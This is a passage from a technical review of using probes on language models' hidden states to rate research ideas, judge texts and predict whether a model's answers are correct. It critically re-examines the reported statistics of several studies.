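| F1 on each class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.0 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Guesser using the true frequencies | 5.4 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 29.2 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Average of the nine probes | 9.5 | 23.4 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 12.5 | 22.3 |
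| Best probe (Gemma-3-27B) | 18.2 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 25.2 |

For the most novel ideas, the probes' average F1 is 12.5, compared with 12.3 for the guesser. The Gemma-3-27B probe did much better, but six of the nine probes scored 10 or lower. Schopf and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that the probes, unlike the closed models, recognise ideas at both extremes of novelty.

Luck can also move a score well away from 20 on a test this small. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the uncertainty in macro-F1. For our guesser and 277 ideas, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 15.3 and 24.7. Only one of the nine probes scored above that range, at 25.2.

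The average of the nine probes is stronger evidence than any single probe. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.8 points, and 22.3 would be nearly three standard errors above chance. But all nine were trained on the same 1,104 ideas and tested on the same 277, so a few test ideas that happened to resemble the right training examples could have raised several scores at once. The standard error of the average is therefore between 0.8 and 2.4 points. These results are consistent with a small real signal, but they could also be due to luck.

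Schopf and colleagues found that larger models didn't do better, which is what we would expect if the differences between models are mostly noise. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, came second to last, and the probe on Gemma-3-4B, one of the two smallest, came second.

### Why use macro-F1 at all?

RINoBench also uses mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted class and the correct one. Predicting class 3 for an idea in class 5, for example, is an error of 2. The probes did not improve on prompting by this measure. Their errors were 1.0 to 1.1, while the same models' errors with the various prompts were mostly 0.9 to 1.0.

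Schopf and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because mean absolute error rewards exactly the caution they wanted to remove. A method that always answers 3 is never off by more than two, whereas one that dares to use 1 and 5 will sometimes be off by three or four. The class frequencies bear them out:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Toss a coin between 3 and 4 | 15.1 | 0.95 |
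| Choose all five classes equally often | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Guess at the true frequencies | 20.0 | 1.20 |
| Six closed models, asked directly | 15.1 to 17.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Nine probes | 20.0 to 25.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

The first four rows can be calculated from the frequencies alone. Always answering 3 gives a smaller mean absolute error than any of the probes, so a low error is poor evidence of judgement here.

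Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that it gives rare classes disproportionate weight and can hide that a classifier's predictions are uninformative. Class 1 has 15 of the 277 test ideas, but its F1 makes up a fifth of the score's weight. The probe on Gemma-3-4B had an F1 of 27.3 on this class, which most likely means that it put seven ideas there and was right about three. Those three ideas contributed 5.5 points to its macro-F1 of 24.4, which would have been about 19 without them.

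The probes look a little better when average error is considered alongside macro-F1. Random guessing that matches the true class frequencies has an average error of 1.20, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for the probes, which may mean that the probes' wrong answers tend to be close to the correct class. But random guessing that chose classes 1 and 5 slightly less often would also get about 1.1.

A rank correlation, like the one in the experiments on reviewers' scores, would avoid both weaknesses, but neither study of RINoBench reports one.

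### Do the models "know" more than they say?

On Schopf and colleagues' account, the closed models form a fairly accurate belief about an idea's novelty and then retreat to a safe answer.

Part of their evidence is the models' written justifications. Those from the closed models covered 65% to 80% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 61% to 70% of those about what was new. Relatively few of the models' points lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

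A model can list the right points without being able to judge how much they matter. Claude Opus 4.5 and the reviewers both identified the parts of the Green's function idea as well established, but they disagreed about whether combining them was new. That question determines whether the idea belongs in class 1 or class 3. The model's reasoning contains no evidence of a hidden judgment that matched the reviewers'.

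RINoBench's scoring also favors long answers. It divides the number of the model's points that the reviewers' justification supports by the number of points in that justification, with a maximum of 100%. If the reviewers made two points, a model can score 100% by making the first in two different ways and never mentioning the second. The closed models tended to write more than the reviewers, often adding at least as many new points about prior work as the reviewers had made in total.

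Avoiding extreme ratings doesn't fully explain the low scores either. Suppose a model could tell the classes apart perfectly but answered only 3 or 4, giving a 3 to every idea in classes 1 to 3 and a 4 to every idea in classes 4 and 5. Its macro-F1 would be 30.5. The closed models scored 15.1 to 17.1, and tossing a coin between 3 and 4 gives 15.1, so they must also have had trouble telling the middle classes apart.

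The other part of the evidence is the probes' success, much of which could come from their training. The prompted models were given at most one example of each class, so they had no information about how common each class was, such as that 12% of the ideas belonged in class 5 and 5% in class 1. The probes were trained on 1,104 labelled examples. The closed models averaged 15.8 and the probes 22.3. Class frequencies alone, without any information about the ideas themselves, would be enough to raise the score from 15.8 to 20, which is about two thirds of the 6.5-point gap.

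The comparison with fine-tuning is the fairest in the study because both methods had the same labelled examples. Fine-tuning still did worse than the probes, so access to the labels doesn't guarantee success. But both methods learn the reviewers' labels, so the comparison doesn't show what the model's own assessment of the ideas was before any training on those labels.

The models that wrote the best justifications did not have the best probes, although we might expect them to if good reasoning produced an accurate hidden judgement. With the probe's verdict inserted, Gemma-3-4B wrote the worst justifications of the nine models, yet its probe was the second best. About 39% of its points about prior work and 44% of its points about new contributions were unsupported. Qwen3-32B's justifications agreed most closely with the reviewers', but its probe scored 21.1, below the average. This is only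 a rough test of how well the models had reasoned beforehand, because each justification had to defend whatever class the probe had picked.

The probes' average is only 2.3 points above what guessing would give, on a scale where a perfect judge gets 100. Even if none of that margin is due to chance, the probes have recovered very little knowledge of which ideas are new. The model may still have a latent judgement of novelty that the probes didn't find.

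### Does the judgement form gradually?

Schopf and colleagues trained probes at ten points in each model's reasoning and response to find out when information about novelty appears. Each model wrote its full reasoning and response without the probe's prediction being inserted. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the nine models.

| Point in the text | Thinking phase | Response |
|---|---|---|
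| First token | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 25% | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 75% | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Last token | 22.3 | 18.2 |

They conclude that the models' representation of novelty forms gradually during the thinking phase, is most fully formed at the end of that phase, and then becomes diluted as the models word their responses.

The average score starts at 20.0, falls slightly and stays near 19 for most of the thinking phase, then jumps at the last token instead of rising gradually. It is back to 19.0 at the first token of the response. A judgement that had built up over hundreds of tokens should leave some trace 75% of the way through, and it would be odd for it to become unreadable as soon as the response began.

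Individual models are even harder to fit to this account. For Gemma-3-4B, the five scores in the thinking phase were 22.7, 16.3, 15.5, 16.9 and 24.4. With a standard error of 2.4 points, most of this movement could be noise. If it were real, the model's representations would have carried information about novelty at the start, lost it for most of the reasoning and regained it at the end. Of the 90 scores in the table, only two fall outside the range of 15.3 to 24.7, which should contain 95% of scores produced by guessing. Pure guessing would put four or five outside it.

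The last thinking token gave the highest of the ten scores in five of the nine models. If all ten points were equally informative, and the models' errors were independent, we'd expect that in about one model. The last token may be where the model combines information from what it has just written before moving on to the response, which would explain why the tokens near it don't show the same signal. That would differ from a belief that grows as the model thinks.

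The improvement over the first token is also uneven across models. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B each gained more than six points, and together they account for nearly two thirds of the total gain. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse at the end than at the start.

Longer reasoning did not go with better results either. GPT-OSS-20B, which ran on its low reasoning setting, wrote 58 tokens of reasoning on average, and its probe scored 22.8. Qwen3-4B wrote 1,056, and its probe scored 20.0. Schopf and colleagues take the lack of a relationship to mean that the position of the token matters more than the length of the reasoning. We would also expect no relationship if the reasoning added little that the probe could use.

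The claim that the response dilutes the signal also depends on the last thinking token. The thinking phase averages 19.8 with that token and 19.2 without it, compared with 19.0 for the response. In four of the nine models, the response has the higher average even when the token is included.

Schopf and colleagues justify their choice of the last thinking token with these results, which come from the test set. The main result of Think-Probe-Respond is therefore the best of ten averages, and some of its lead over chance probably comes from that selection. Choosing the token by cross-validation on the 1,104 training ideas would remove this advantage. Retraining the probes on shuffled labels would show how often nine of them average 22.3 by chance, and would account for any luck they share because they use the same ideas.

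## Is a probe a better judge than the model's own verdict?

A probe usually picks the better of two texts more accurately than the model whose hidden states it reads. But much of its lead comes from a few tests on which the models' verdicts are unusually bad. The lead may also disappear when a model rates texts one at a time, as reviewers do with research ideas.

The two studies of research ideas can't show whether a probe is a better judge than the model's own verdict, because the prompted models were at a disadvantage. Fairer comparisons exist for summaries, stories and chatbot answers, where human preferences are easier to collect.

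### How a verdict loses information

A model's written score is often too coarse to separate two responses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate pairs of chatbot responses to 5,000 prompts, scoring each response separately. They used GPT-4's preference in each pair as the label. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and a lower one in 7.4%. The other 42.5% were ties. A scale from 1 to 10 still left 27.1% tied. The models also rated nearly everything highly. Qwen2.5-70B gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10.

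The scores also changed from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues had each model rate each response ten times, with the usual randomness in how a model picks its next token. The most consistent models gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, while the least consistent did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

The order of the texts and the format of the answer can also change a verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that one part of a model evaluates the text and separate parts turn that evaluation into a rating or a category, so the same evaluation can lead to conflicting verdicts. Models may also choose safe answers, as they did when they put most research ideas in the middle novelty classes.

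You don't always need hidden states to recover what the verdict loses. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Averaging the scores a model could give, weighted by their probabilities, can separate responses that would get the same written score. Suppose a model gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and another a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9. It will most likely write 8 for both, but the averages are 7.6 and 8.3. Girrbach and colleagues also asked the models whether each response was good, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The table compares these two methods, which don't need labels, with linear probes, which do.

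| | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, picking the better response | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B, picking the better response | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Phi-4, correlation with known ratings | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, correlation with known ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Each model has a label-free score that picks the better response as well as its probe does, but the best score differs by model, and you would need labels to find out which one to trust. The results also vary widely between the ten benchmarks that were averaged. With Phi-4, the probe was right 84% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, compared with 67% for the probability-weighted score. On RewardBench, the probe was right 76% of the time and the weighted score 89%.

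The probes were worse at rating single responses than the model was when asked directly. This may be partly because the ratings were scored by Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect that their training method pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes.

The verdict's biases also appear in the hidden states. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that inputs designed to bias a judge's score shift its hidden states along directions specific to each type of bias. A probe could pick up those directions as easily as a direction for quality.

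### How a pairwise probe works

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, compare texts with contrast pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in their last token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put both texts into one prompt as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask which is, say, more coherent.
2. Make two copies of the prompt. Add a sentence to one that names Choice 1 as the more coherent text, and a sentence to the other that names Choice 2.
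3. Run the model on both copies and record the last token's hidden state in each. Call these h₁ and h₂.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of texts. Then subtract the average h₁, written μ₁, from every h₁, and the average h₂, written μ₂, from every h₂. This removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2".
5. For each pair of texts, compute d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂).

The two copies contain the same texts, so information about their topic should mostly cancel in the last step. What remains should depend on which ending fits better. Here is an example with invented hidden states of two numbers, where μ₁ is (5, 4) and μ₂ is (4, 3):

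| Pair of texts | h₁ | h₂ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| B | (7, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| C | (3, 3) | (5, 2) | (−3, 0) |
| D | (4, 6) | (6, 5) | (−3, 0) |

The second number varies from pair to pair, as information about the topic would, but it is always 1 higher in h₁ than in h₂, so it drops out of d. The first number divides the pairs into two groups.

A supervised probe learns what those groups mean from human preferences. It is an ordinary logistic regression that takes d as input instead of a single hidden state and outputs the probability that Choice 1 is better.

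The label-free probe uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the d's vary the most. In the example, that direction is the first number, so PCA would separate A and B from C and D without any labels. PCA can't tell which end of the direction means that Choice 1 is better, so someone has to check at least one case where the better choice is known.

The label-free version works only if the fit of the ending is the largest difference left after the subtractions, which isn't guaranteed. A preference for longer texts would also remain, since it too makes one ending fit better than the other. RePE, which also looks for the direction of greatest variation, failed on ICLR abstracts.

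### Small models with probes against larger ones

*RepEval* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a probe might need only a few labels. It gave Mistral-7B five or 20 pairs of good and bad texts and used PCA to combine the differences between each pair's hidden states into one direction. A new text's score is its position along that direction. The training pairs came from different datasets than the tests, so the direction had to work on unfamiliar kinds of text.

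Sheng and colleagues compared scores with human ratings across 13 tests of fluency, consistency and coherence. The average Spearman correlation was 0.44 for the probe, with either five or 20 pairs, compared with 0.29 when they asked Mistral-7B for a score directly and 0.37 when they asked GPT-4.

To compare two texts, they ran the pair through the model in both orders and checked which order gave a representation further along the direction for "the first one is better".

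| Accuracy in picking the better text | Mistral-7B, asked | Mistral-7B, RepEval with 20 pairs | GPT-4, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 67.4% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| MT-Bench | 63.8% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Auto-J | 60.9% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| Preference Bench | 79.4% | 87.9% | 85.5% |

The probe does much better than the same model's verdict on all four benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-4 is mainly of historical interest because it used a 2023 version.

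Maiya and colleagues tested the idea on many more models, from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters, using three collections of summaries and stories and three tests of common sense. To be fairer to the prompted models, they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities of the answers. The label-free probe still did better in every case except one with the smallest model. Within each family of models, a small model's probe almost always did better than the verdicts of much larger models.

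With 5,000 labelled comparisons for training, the supervised probe did even better. On Google's Gemma 2 models, it also beat both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, when all three used the same labels. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better than the probe with enough labels, but they didn't test how many it would need.

They split the comparisons at random, so the same summary may have appeared in both the training and test sets, paired with different summaries. That would help any method that learns from labels, but it can't explain why the label-free probe did better than prompting.

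*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that judging takes much less capacity than writing, so a small model's hidden states can replace a large model's verdict. In the experiments, Llama-3-8B answered questions in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and fluency. Li and colleagues then trained probes on small models to predict these scores. The probes' accuracy therefore means their agreement with DeepSeek-V3, and no human judged the answers.

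The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over five aspects and three sets of questions. Scores are weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size.

| Method | Exact score, 1 to 5 | High or low |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 18.0 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 19.9 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| Guessing at the true frequencies | 20.0 | 52.0 |

Li and colleagues balanced their data to have equal numbers of each score, which explains the last row. Prompting and fine-tuning did no better than guessing, so the probe's lead of more than 30 points is over methods that had not learned the task. The fine-tuned model may have had too little training data. Li and colleagues kept only as many answers for each score as the rarest score had, so some probes trained on fewer than 100 answers. The test sets had between 17 and 142 answers, so any single result is unreliable, but the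 average over 15 results is much more reliable.

Li and colleagues also tested their probes on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The probes' F1 for exact scores was between 57 and 65 for fluency but only between 23 and 29 for factuality, where guessing would get 20. If that pattern is general, it counts against using probes to judge ideas, since whether a proposal's claims are true matters more than how well it reads.

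### Where the lead comes from

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested 50 open models as judges on eight sets of paired answers, and a human had chosen the better answer in each pair. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human, averaged over the 50 judges. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
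|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU safety data | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
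| Average | 66% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 72.1% |

The probe outperforms the model's verdict from a single order by 14.4 points on average. Asking the model in both orders reduces that lead to 9.6 points and requires no labels or access to hidden states. Most of the remaining lead comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, it averages about 2.5 points.

LLMBar includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer is written to look better. A judge that favors the better-looking answer will therefore do worse than chance on them, as 72% of the 50 judges did. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time, so a probe trained on labels could achieve most of its 84.6% accuracy by learning that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked for this by removing the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, from the hidden states before training.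 The probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% after training on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contain some information about which answer is better beyond those nine features, but it accounts for only about half of the probe's lead over chance.

The probe helped more on the benchmarks where length alone better predicted the human choice, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that reading hidden states helps when surface features distort the model's verdict, and they recommend checking for this distortion first.

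They tested this on two sets of human ratings for answers in Indian languages, where the judges scored one answer at a time. With no second answer, position and length could not bias a comparison, so they expected the probe to have no advantage, and it had none. On one set, the probe's correlation with the human ratings was 0.017, compared with −0.006 for the judges' own scores. On the other, the figures were −0.053 and 0.013. All four are close to zero, so neither method distinguished good answers from bad ones. This is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can improve on a judge whose scores track quality.

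Other studies, including RepEval, do find an advantage for single texts. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that information from the middle and upper layers often matches human scores better than the final layer does, without any fine-tuning. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the benefit depends on where the error arises. Reading an earlier stage should help if the model evaluates a text well but expresses its score badly, but not if the evaluation itself is poor.

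Bias at the output stage does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's hidden states that encoded its preference for longer answers, and removed that direction while the model ran. The preference disappeared, but the verdicts agreed with humans no more often. If the bias had been masking a correct judgement, we would expect agreement to rise.

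### A probe for the right answer and a probe for the model's answer

Multiple-choice questions offer a cleaner test, because the labels don't depend on taste. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* uses them to compare the knowledge probe, which predicts the correct option, with the prediction probe, which predicts the option the model will choose. The two would agree if the model always chose according to the information the knowledge probe reads.

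How often the probe and the model's own verdict disagree depends heavily on the kind of question. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe scored.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
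| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU (social sciences) | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | +0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

On the ordinary tests of knowledge, the probe did little better than the models' own answers. The large gains came on questions that tend to lead the model into a particular mistake. In BBQ, for example, about half the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice for them is "undetermined". Llama-3.1-8B chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, depending on the topic, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%.

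On the study's interpretation, the model has the right answer in its hidden states but overrides it with a preference for definite answers. But a probe would also learn from its training labels that "undetermined" is correct about half the time, information the model wasn't given. The probe can't succeed on frequency alone, because it has to recognise when and where that option applies. Even so, some of the 29 points may come from knowing the class frequencies, an advantage the novelty probes also had.

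The weights of the probe for the correct option define one direction per option, as do the weights of the probe for the model's choice. The average angle between the two sets of directions is 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approaches 90 degrees in the later layers, which is about what two random sets would have. The model's information about the correct option and its choice therefore lie along increasingly separate directions.

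The study then uses this to change the model's answers, with a method it calls KAPPA. While the model runs, KAPPA adjusts the hidden state h so that the prediction probe would give each option the score that the knowledge probe gives it, and changes as little else as possible. Write W_k for the knowledge probe's weights and W_p for the prediction probe's, and leave out the constants. The smallest change to h that achieves this is:

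h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀW_p)⁻¹ (W_kᵀh − W_pᵀh)

The last bracket holds the differences between the two probes' scores, and the rest of the formula converts those differences into a change in the hidden state. KAPPA narrowed the gap and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods that adjust a model while it runs. Some of the benefit carried over to tasks that need similar skills and to questions without fixed options.

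This is good evidence that the prediction directions influence the answer, since changing them changes the model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the model had knowledge it was failing to use, because the knowledge probe was trained on the correct answers and KAPPA feeds the probe's choice back into the model. Accuracy would rise in the same way if the probe's correct choices came partly from its own training rather than from knowledge already in the model.

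### Is it fair to compare a probe with a prompt?

Most of these comparisons give the probe hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and the prompted model none. From the labels, a probe can learn how strict the judges are, how common each answer is, and which surface features to use or ignore. A person would also do better after seeing a few hundred labelled examples.

The label-free probe is the best reply to this objection. Maiya and colleagues' version had no more information about human preferences than the prompted model did, apart from the choice of sign, and it still beat the prompted model nearly every time. RepEval's five pairs were also too few to teach Mistral-7B much about human taste. So labels can't be the whole reason that probes beat verdicts in small open models. But Maiya and colleagues' largest label-free gains could partly reflect how badly their models followed instructions,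 and they expect the gap between probes and verdicts to narrow as models improve. Mukherjee and Sitaram's results fit that expectation. Across their eight benchmarks, using a probe added about 15 points for the weakest quarter of judges and about 6 for the strongest quarter.

*JudgeBreak* is the only one of these studies that uses a recent large model as the prompted judge. It covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. It compares probes on Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.4, asked without examples, and several reward models, which are trained to predict the responses people prefer. The probes had an average pairwise accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best competitor. They won only 43 of the 95 settings, but their average was higher because some of their wins were very large.

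The largest gaps between the probes and the reward models were on creative writing that experts had annotated, where the probes reached 96% and the reward models 11% to 15%. Reversing the reward models' answers would make them right 85% to 89% of the time, and a few labelled pairs would be enough to show that the answers should be reversed. This would shrink the gap from roughly 80 points to between 7 and 11. The reward models had learned something close to the experts' standard, but backwards, while the probes had the labels they needed to get the sign right.

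Labels also help to choose which layer to probe. In *JudgeBreak*, choosing the layer by cross-validation improved accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as the probes' lead over the best competitor.

A prompted judge can use labels too. *JudgeBreak* tests this with DSPy, a program that uses labelled examples to improve a prompt automatically. GPT-5.4 with the optimised prompt came closer to the probes on some tasks but still trailed them on the hardest creative and specialised ones, and its verdicts continued to depend on the order of the texts. No method did much better than chance where the human annotators disagreed with one another, and accuracy levelled off at 57% on two such datasets.

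Mukherjee and Sitaram gave every method the same 256 human labels and compared them on four benchmarks with six judges:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 56.8% |
| Verdict, both orders | 60.0% |
| Prompt that warns against length and position bias | 61.7% |
| Probe | 68.2% |

The methods nominally had equal access to labels, but a fixed warning in the prompt cannot learn from 256 examples. The probe again did better than these methods on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 and about as well on the other two benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include a judge that sees some of the labelled pairs in its prompt. The prompting results that Li and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues report also come from prompts without such examples.

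Fine-tuning does learn from the labels, so it is a better comparison, but the results conflict. Maiya and colleagues' probes beat both kinds of fine-tuning. Mukherjee and Sitaram fully fine-tuned a model with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 labels, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. They used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting it, and nearly all the drop was on safety questions. Without those questions, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, still well below the probe's 78.1%.

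With equal numbers of labels, LoRA raised average accuracy in their tests from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe raised it to 63.4%. The probe had only 41 adjustable parameters, so a larger one might have done better. But the result shows that, with good training, a model can learn to state a better verdict than a probe reads from it. The fine-tuned models that lost to probes on review scores and novelty may have been poorly trained.

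For anyone with a few hundred labels and an open model, a probe is still the easier choice. It trains in moments, leaves the model unchanged, and seldom does much worse than the model's own verdict when both orders of a pair are counted. Whether a probe would beat a strong current model at judging research ideas is unknown, because no one has compared the two on the same labelled ideas.

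## Do hidden states show whether the model's own answer will be right?

In mathematics, a probe that reads a model's hidden states before it writes anything can predict better than chance whether the model will solve a problem, and slightly better than a classifier given only the problem's text. But these predictions are mainly about the problem and the model. Judging an idea requires knowing whether a particular approach is promising, and probes did poorly at this in the best study of the question.

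### How the forecast works

Researchers record a model's hidden state after it reads a problem, let it write a solution, and train a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the final answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this design mostly for factual questions. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) applied it to multi-step reasoning problems in *Knowing Before Saying*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B three collections of maths problems: Olympiad problems, Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). For each model and collection, they kept equal numbers of successes and failures, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers.

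As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, a much smaller and older language model that read only the text.

| Model and problems | BERT | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 7.3 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 3.0 |
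| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 1.6 |

The probe was more accurate than BERT in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. But the probe averaged 68.2% and BERT averaged 63.9%, so BERT achieved about three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing from the text alone. Afzal and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best of 33 layers by its accuracy on the test problems, which could account for some of the probe's smaller leads.

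They conclude that the hidden states encode information about the model's intermediate calculations that BERT doesn't have access to. Another possibility is that Llama and Mistral represent maths problems better than BERT does. We could test this by training a probe to predict from Mistral's hidden states which problems Llama solves. If it did as well as a probe trained on Llama's hidden states, the information would be about the problem rather than Llama's calculations.

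Another concern is that the models had to stop after 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad responses averaged 402 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. A probe could predict those failures just by detecting which problems need long solutions.

### What else can a probe predict?

The length of a response is in fact easy to predict. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states from the prompt to predict six features of the coming response:

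- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its agreement or disagreement with a statement would match the facts

The probes' predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated strongly with the actual responses of models tuned to follow instructions, and more weakly with those of untuned models. The probes also beat random guessing on the other four features. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and both groups did far worse than the probes. The untuned models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better.

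Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning, but the probes could be detecting what the prompt alone makes likely. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem takes several paragraphs to answer whether or not the model has planned them, and the opening of a story makes some animals more likely than others. A text-only classifier like the BERT baseline would have tested for this better than random guessing, which is too weak a baseline to rule it out. Dong and colleagues also leave open whether the model uses the information that the probes find.

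### Does the forecast improve as the model works?

Dong and colleagues tested two of the features, the animal and the correctness of the answer, at later points in the response. The probes' accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the plan. However, they reused probes trained on the prompt, which may miss the same information if hidden states in the middle of a response encode it differently.

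Afzal and colleagues avoided this by training a new probe at each point, and they found no such dip in the middle:

| Share of the response written | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
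| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

The largest jump, to 80.2%, came about because when Mistral got an AQuA problem wrong, it often wrote that the answer options must contain a mistake. BERT could use this clue too, and its accuracy on these problems rose from 60.1% to 71.8%.

For Llama's Olympiad problems, seeing the whole solution didn't help at all. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the important information early, perhaps including the answer. To test this, they interrupted Llama partway through 100 solutions from each collection and asked for its answer. Halfway through, its answer matched its final answer in only 28 of the Olympiad solutions, 42 from Cn-k12 and 40 from AQuA. Interrupting a model may confuse it, so these figures could understate what it had worked out.

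*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests this differently, by copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning into a run where the same model has to answer immediately. On average, this recovered the answer for 17% of the states in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B, so most individual states don't contain enough to produce it.

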